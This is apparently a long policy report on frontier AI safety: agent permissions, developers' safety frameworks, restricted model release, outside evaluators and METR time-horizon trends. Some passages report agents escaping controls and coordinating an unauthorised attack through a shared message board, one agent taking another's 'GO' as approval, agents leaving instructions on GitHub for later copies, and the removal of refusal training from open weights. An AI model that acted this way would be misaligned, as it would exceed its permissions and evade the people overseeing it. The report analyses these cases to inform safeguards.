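Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so mistakes that are rare for one copy may be routine for the group. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error each day, a single copy will make one about every 27 years, while 50,000 copies will make five a day.

That calculation treats the copies' errors as independent, but copies of a model share its weaknesses. If the accounts agent misreads a new tax form, every company that uses the agent may file the wrong figures in the same week. The average number of errors could stay the same, but they would arrive together, when the people who correct them are already busy.

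Limits on individual agents can also provide very little protection when there are many of them. If each of the 50,000 agents may spend $500 without approval, together they may spend $25 million. Their owner therefore also needs a limit on total spending and a way to stop all the agents at once.

Copies working together can also achieve things that none could alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face incident while at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

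Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone, so a test of one agent would have set the upper limit too low. OpenAI had not intended these agents to form a team, so a developer has to consider what copies could do together even when it plans to run them separately. One check is to list everything that two copies can both write to and read from. That list would have included the package service at OpenAI and, in AISI's tests, the public website GitHub, where one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

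### Deciding what an agent may do

Someone setting up an agent can begin by listing its permissions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, recommends considering the actions an agent can take, not only its tools. For instance, a single connection to GitHub may let an agent both read proposed changes to a program and commit new code. The framework then gives systems with riskier actions more scrutiny than low-risk ones.

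The next task is to estimate the worst outcome the agent could cause, based on what each permission could lead to. The accounts agent, for example, could find a password in the email it reads and use it to get into the bank account. The permissions of any tools the agent uses belong on the list too. The estimate can be rough, because its main purpose is to distinguish an agent that could waste an afternoon from one that could empty the account.

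The owner can then remove whatever the task does not require. The accounts agent can work from a copy of the ledger, and it can have an email account of its own, with no old messages in it. If the agent does need a tool, *The Loss of Control Playbook* suggests narrowing what it may do with that tool. AISI's agents had open internet access so that they could download software, and a short list of approved sites might have been enough for that. (OpenAI's agents escaped through a service for downloading software, so even a short list needs monitoring.)

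These restrictions have drawbacks. An agent that has to ask for every file is of little use, and a hacking test without internet access may underestimate what a real attacker could do. AISI still wants realistic tests and is building finer network controls for its simulated networks. Its staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default.

Human approval works best for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose that 500 of the better accounts agent's 10,000 monthly actions are irreversible payments. An error on one of these costs $38,100, and an error on any other action costs $100, so the average cost of an error is still $2,000. If a clerk checks those 500 payments and catches 90% of the errors, the expected harm falls from $100,000 to about $14,300 a month. Checking all 10,000 actions might well do less good, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests a day tend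 to stop reading them.

Software has to enforce the approval, as Lemkin's ignored freeze showed. The approval also has to come through a channel that only authorised people can use. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, according to OpenAI.

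Finally, the owner has to repeat the review when the model changes. Sharkey and colleagues recommended audits when access widens, but AISI's agents had the same kind of access that AISI had accepted for earlier models. Replacing the model behind an agent may take only a small settings change, and the new model keeps the old one's permissions. Before making that change, the owner should go through the list again and ask which limits worked only because the old model could not find a way round them.

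## Matching safeguards and release to the capability level

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. Something else has to prevent the harm, and the developer's frontier safety framework should specify in advance what that will be. A developer that decides only after the test, with a finished model ready to sell, will be tempted to choose a cheap measure.

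### What a crossed threshold triggers

A developer can protect the model's weights from theft, filter dangerous requests and answers, monitor use, require approval from senior people, restrict who may use the model, or halt. These measures can't replace one another, because they block different paths to harm. A filter on the company's website doesn't stop a thief who has copied the weights and runs the model without it. Protecting the weights doesn't stop a customer from getting harmful help from the public version. Neither measure stops a misaligned model from sabotaging work inside the company, so the company also has to monitor the model and limit what it can access.

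In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse. Under this plan, the company first decides which safeguards each customer gets. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous content, then check requests and answers in real time and can stop an answer partway through. Slower monitoring reviews conversations afterwards. For example, a model that needs little compute can scan everything and send anything suspicious to a better model. Finally, Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and patches them.

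The same plan requires approval from several people for access to the weights, time limits on that access, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic put these protections, which it calls ASL-3, into force in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the security standard without renaming it, by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

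Senior approval makes a named person answerable for the decision, but it doesn't block any path by itself. A halt blocks every path that runs through the new model, and it is the only option when no adequate safeguard exists. It is also the most expensive option, so a framework's wording on halts matters most.

### What three developers have promised

The table compares the latest version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* (which OpenAI is rewriting), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025).

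| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised before release | At the biological and chemical thresholds, protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that an internal governance body accepts |
| Promised during development | A delay if needed, but only while Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safety cases for large internal uses of models that reach advanced AI research thresholds |
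| Only recommended | A "strong argument" for safety at every threshold, with much stronger security at the higher ones | Nothing marked as such | A security level for each threshold, addressed to the whole field |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If rivals do less | The recommendations stay recommendations | OpenAI may lower its requirements, after saying so publicly | Google DeepMind may not adopt some measures |

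All three companies allow themselves to loosen their commitments if competitors are less careful. They also wrote these documents and can rewrite them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's main reason to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore probably its reputation.

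### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The promise always had an exception, which in the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

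Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. The two lists in the current version are as follows.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the industry |
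|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
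| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish what its models can do, what they tend to do and how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish reports with outside review | The same kind of argument for state-backed attackers, and for malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

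RAND's security level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's plan for novel weapons doesn't require security that strong, although a state-backed team is one of the likelier groups to have the money and scientists to build such a weapon.

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document in place of the lost promise. One, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months and covers all of the company's public models, as well as internal ones that pose significantly more risk. It compares the models' abilities with the threats and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must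 approve it too.

The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not have to meet. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties the company had run since April.

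### The reasons for the change, and the reply

Anthropic changed the policy mainly because of competition. If it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company admits that this had not yet happened, but it thought this outcome likely enough to prepare for.

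Williams and Freund describe a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. That incentive may have affected the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month as the revision. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and it might not have done so if less had depended on the result.

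Anthropic gives other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its models reached a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show whether they were dangerous or safe. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic also found that governments were moving slowly and that no single company could provide some of the protections it might need. RAND considers its highest security level, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

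Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is a serious sacrifice, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment approached. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. The point about incentives is also weaker than it looks, because declaring a threshold crossed now has milder consequences for Anthropic, which lets it declare more honestly but also makes the declaration less protective of the public.

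Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Openly dropping the promise seemed better to them than either. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing similar reports. They would have liked more promises that put little burden on the company, such as a minimum level of investment in the roadmap's goals.

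They had also doubted that Anthropic would really have paused under the old policy. Nine months later it did slow down, though it cited no rule requiring it to. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic first wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This came three weeks after the company decided that it had met its AI research threshold. It based that decision on what it expected from future models, according to a passage quoted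 in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, and the original critics should give it some weight. It is weaker evidence about the policy, because the company chose the length of the delay and can choose differently next time. With a rule, outsiders would have known what had to be true before training could restart.

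### One model in two versions

A developer can release a dangerous model to a limited group of users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. By June the organisations had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to TechSpot.

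Anthropic then released the next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. When a request to Fable touches certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the redirected requests are harmless.

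An example with invented numbers shows why Anthropic would switch users who trigger the safeguards to a weaker model instead of banning them. Suppose that people have 10 million sessions with Fable a day, that one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and that the safeguards trigger in 5% of all sessions and catch 95% of the attempts. They trigger 500,000 times a day and catch 95 of the 100 attempts. Only about one trigger in 5,300 involves an attacker, so a ban would punish thousands of innocent people for each guilty one. A weaker answer harms innocent users much less. The argument that the fallback is safe is partly an inability argument, because it depends on what Opus 4.8 cannot do. The other five attempts still reach the full model every day, and Anthropic has to find them afterwards through monitoring.

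The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. In 2024 the company planned to judge such applicants on their general trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Anthropic can also lift one set of safeguards and leave the rest. VKTR reported that in June it was planning to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. A vaccine laboratory doesn't need to break into networks, and keeping the cyber safeguards limits what a thief could do with its login.

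Vetting works only if the people Anthropic turns down stay out. An unauthorised group reportedly got access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch, according to a VKTR headline. A verified company may also have thousands of employees, and Anthropic has not checked each of them.

Restricted release can also end quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Its safeguards may have improved that fast. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic had not said in advance what the safeguards would have to achieve, and outsiders could not check whether they had achieved it.

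### Assigning access by tier

Anthropic decides for itself who may use Mythos. Toh and Jain, whose levels of autonomy describe how closely people supervise an agent, would have regulators or independent institutes decide this for every model. They propose three tiers of user access:

- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for students and the public. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
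- AI for Exploration covers stronger models for research and business. Users may have to register and prove their identity, and the conditions tighten as capability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations get access, with logs of what they do, and nobody may download the weights.

An assessor rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings decides the tier, so a developer can't get a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it a homework helper. Dangerous-capability evaluations should count most at the border of the top tier, and training compute should set only a minimum.

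The proposal rightly separates what a system can do from who may use it, and an outside assessor would remove the developer's incentive to rate its own model generously. But under the highest-rating rule, limits added to a model's capability after training don't lower its rating. Fable 5.2 would go in the top tier because of its underlying model, however good its filters were, since a system's safety record can change the conditions within its tier but can't move it to a lower one. To keep the model's hacking skills from the public, the rule would also take away its help with ordinary programming. With Anthropic's two versions, the hacking skills are dealt with and the public loses much less, at least while the filters work.

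The autonomy rating has a different problem in the lowest tier, where anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to tools and let it run for days, raising its autonomy without a new assessment. The assessor would therefore have to rate the most autonomous agent anyone could build from the weights, which requires the kind of safety margin that is hardest to establish.

Tiers like these would be most useful as a common minimum standard for who may get an unfiltered model. At present, an applicant whom one company rejects can apply to another, which does not have to ask the same questions.

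### When anyone can download the weights

All of these arrangements depend on the developer keeping the weights, because it has no control over a copy that someone has downloaded.

Training a model to refuse doesn't solve this, because the refusals are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred examples. These are old models, and developers may have made refusals more durable since. But the person removing them can try as often as they like, and the developer can't respond. A similar attack has worked on a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but that developer could at least detect the attack and cut off the customer. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide beforehand whether to release it, assuming that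 every safeguard will fail for some users.

Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can achieve. If Anthropic restricts a dangerous ability, that protects people only until somebody publishes an unrestricted model with the same ability. In the passage about the training delay, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei heads one of the competitors. The lag for open weights could also be longer, because some Chinese models are closed. For hacking, AISI's tests suggest that the lag is shorter, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 about four months after Opus 4.6 was released.

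If open-weight models lag by four months to a year, which is the likely range, one with the skills that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 would appear between August 2026 and April 2027. The lag will vary with the skill, and an open-weight model that matches the restricted one on some tasks may not match it on all of them. But a company that restricts a model should plan for the restriction to lose most of its value within a year.

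Whether that is long enough depends on what people do in the meantime. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws, and the fixes will still work after attackers gain similar capabilities. Ten thousand reported flaws is a good start, but developers still have to write the fixes and every customer has to install them. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can immunize people against a virus that does not exist yet. A year's delay there is mainly useful for strengthening other obstacles, such as gene synthesis companies' screening of orders.

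The lag also gives an idea of how much of its lead a developer gives up by being cautious. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, so Anthropic could delay that long and still stay ahead of Chinese rivals. Other US companies are closer competitors, and Amodei describes US companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

### Taking the ability out of the model

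A developer that wants to publish its weights can also make the model less capable of the harm. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026, publishing the weights twelve days later. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

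The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker cares more about the successes. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried each task twice would succeed 96% of the time, more often than with one attempt by the uncensored version. Attempts are rarely that independent, but a second try could still recover much of what Moonshot removed.

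The likely reason is that hacking depends mostly on general skills. A model that can read a large program, notice where it goes wrong and test its guesses can find security flaws without having studied attacks. Moonshot could remove those skills only by making the model bad at programming, and most customers want it for programming. Because the weights are public, anyone with a collection of attack examples can also train the model on them.

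Removing documents from the training data may work better where the harm depends on specialised knowledge a model can't easily work out for itself, as some steps in biology might. But removal there would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a number that shows how little it gained from filtering. The result suggests that a developer should test a filtered model exactly as it would any other, and not assume that the model lacks an ability because it never saw the relevant documents.

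### Who checks the developer

Most of this depends on the developer's own account of its models and safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism, as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

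Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires. METR reviewed the part of the August 2026 Risk Report on automated research, using a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a review that reported no problems had had important information removed.

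METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been able to veto the review, it might not have included the second finding. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, so it came too late to inform the original decision, though it could inform later ones.

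Evaluators who work inside the company should be faster. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

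OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. If a delay means a warning comes out after a model's release, customers and regulators lose their chance to act on it. The agreed scope also matters because assessors can't report on systems they aren't shown.

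Using several assessors makes it less likely that they all miss the same thing. But METR now works inside two of the leading developers, and relatively few people have the skills for this work, so a mistake in METR's methods could affect the checks on both.

The US government has begun to ask for outside checks too. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may work for a month without standards to check against. None of the six companies is Chinese, so the group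 excludes Moonshot and the other developers whose open-weight models help determine how long an American restriction lasts.

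## Tracking capability by the tasks models complete

Claude Opus 4.6 completed, on average, less than a third of the steps in The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks. About two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them. A developer that planned its safeguards around the earlier result would soon have found them inadequate. An upper limit applies to only one model, so an assessor also needs to know how fast models are improving and when to test again.

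A single benchmark can't track capability for long, because the best models soon score near its maximum. METR avoids this by rating every model on a common scale, based on how long people need to complete the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and usually sets the probability at 50%. Its method has four steps.

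1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that a computer can grade. The original 170 included picking the shell script out of four files (3 seconds), repairing the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
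3. Run the model on each task several times and count its successes.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people take to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever the value of β.

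Suppose that a model makes 50 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these invented results.

| Human time | Successes out of 50 | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 46 | 92% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 42 | 84% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 24 | 48% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 20% | 20% |

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. For these results, β is 1 and h, the model's 50% time horizon, is four hours.

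A four-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and when the model succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading that the model can work alone for four hours.

### Which success rate to use

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

The four-hour model therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour, a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes, and a 5% horizon of 76 hours. In the 2025 paper, real models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons.

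Which horizon matters depends on the harm. A hacker who can try fifty networks can do a lot with a model that succeeds 5% of the time, so even the 50% horizon understates what the model can do for that hacker. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the trend, points out that users need a higher success rate when they can't easily check the result or when failure would do serious damage. Both conditions apply to a novice with a protocol for making a virus, so the 80% horizon is a better guide there. They also apply to a company that lets an agent make payments, which should want to know the 99% horizon.

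A developer is therefore using the wrong number if it quotes its model's 80% horizon to show that the model is still weak at hacking. Horizons at extreme success rates are also the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 76-hour figure in the example is correct only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the longest task in the table.

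Even the 80% figure is disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, and according to the reanalysis, METR's curve describes only a typical task of a given length. But when METR tried other reasonable curves, most gave a longer 80% horizon, in some cases twice as long.

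### The record since 2025

The table shows how METR's estimates have changed. The November figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

| Date | Leading model METR had measured | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | 7 months, since 2019 |
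| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes (2.8 to 12 hours) | 4.3 months since 2023, or 2.9 since 2024 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55 hours) | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | 3.6 months |

Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. The models in the table fit the faster rate. The horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about 40 hours in autumn 2026, which is a little over five doublings, or one every three and a half to four months.

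Some of the apparent speed-up in January came from a change of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then remeasured 14 models. The measured time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

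Forecasts based on the slower trend now look too slow. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that trend and predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the November rate continues, models will reach it around the middle of 2027. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and put the chance of more than 40 hours at one in five. She withdrew this forecast in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers had less room to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR's trend showed no sign of this slowdown by November.

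### Work that needs judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as it can for most programming and mathematics. A computer can also check the results of METR's tasks, so these tasks may show models at their best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at harder-to-grade work, as well as much longer tasks, for the November update.

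Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on two tests of AI models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at design, however. METR rated the best work of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". The bar seems low if designs above it are still not useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain difficult to establish.

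These results matter more for some threats than for others. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, so the fast trend is probably a fair guide to hacking. Developing a new biological weapon requires a team to choose between unproven ideas, which nobody can check quickly. The low feasibility scores of the plans that scientists made with Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest the same weakness. But an assessor also can't comfortably base an upper limit on a rating that goes from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year.

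### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

METR's method depends on timing skilled people, which is slow and expensive, or on estimating how long they would take. Epoch AI's index uses existing benchmark scores, but no two models have been tested on quite the same benchmarks, and some benchmarks are harder than others.

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with models and benchmarks:

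expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example with a equal to 1 shows how this links models tested on different benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on benchmark X, so if the difficulty of X is set to zero, A's capability is also zero. Model B scores 88% on X, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, Y, so the difficulty of Y is 3, one unit above B's capability. Model C was tested only on Y and scored 73%, so its capability is 4, one unit above the difficulty of Y. C is therefore four units more capable than A, but this comparison depends entirely on B having been tested on both benchmarks.

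Epoch AI says its index joins 41 benchmarks in this way. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define a temperature scale. Anyone can convert an index value back into the score a model at that level should get on each benchmark. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability takes models from failing to nearly perfect, so the benchmark soon becomes useless for comparing them. A benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

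Anthropic has adapted Epoch's program for its own use. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the public benchmarks with the private ones, so the kind of link that model B provided in the example is weak, and Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch's. An outsider can learn something from a change in the slope of Anthropic's index but very little from a single value.

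### Noticing a change of pace

To detect an acceleration, Epoch fits a straight line to the index over time, then a line that bends at one date, and checks whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Detection can take months. Suppose the best models' scores have risen by one point a month, with individual models scoring up to two points above or below the line, and the pace doubles in January. By March the best model is only two points above the old line, which could easily be luck. By June it is five points above, and the change is fairly clear. At METR's November rate, horizons would have more than doubled between January and June.

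Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single starting date. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that progress on the index inside Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

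### How far to trust the numbers

The most common complaint about time horizons is that METR's tasks are unlike real work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. When METR gave contractors problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, so a task that METR counts as eight hours might take an insider one hour. Models also do worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues replied that performance on the messier half of their tasks had improved at a similar rate to performance on the rest, which suggests that realism affects how well models perform more than how fast they improve.

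OpenAI's records of what its employees ask agents to do are now the best way to check that reply. OpenAI published its report, *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

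These four numbers are enough for a rough version of METR's fit if we treat every task as the middle length of its band. The 50% horizon comes out at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found much the same. An extrapolation of METR's chart gave the best models of September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work. The ratio was 33 when both estimates were for the same model.

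Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth. This is a strong objection to using them to predict when AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one to using them to predict harm. OpenAI counts a task as a failure if the agent needed any help, and some of the tasks may have been impossible as its employees described them. An attacker can choose a well-defined job with an easily checked result, such as breaking into a server, and can give the agent a hint when it gets stuck. METR's tasks are probably more like such a job than like ordinary work at OpenAI.

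The tasks also come mostly from software. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by a factor of a thousand or so. A developer therefore can't use a software horizon to judge how close a model is to a biological threshold.

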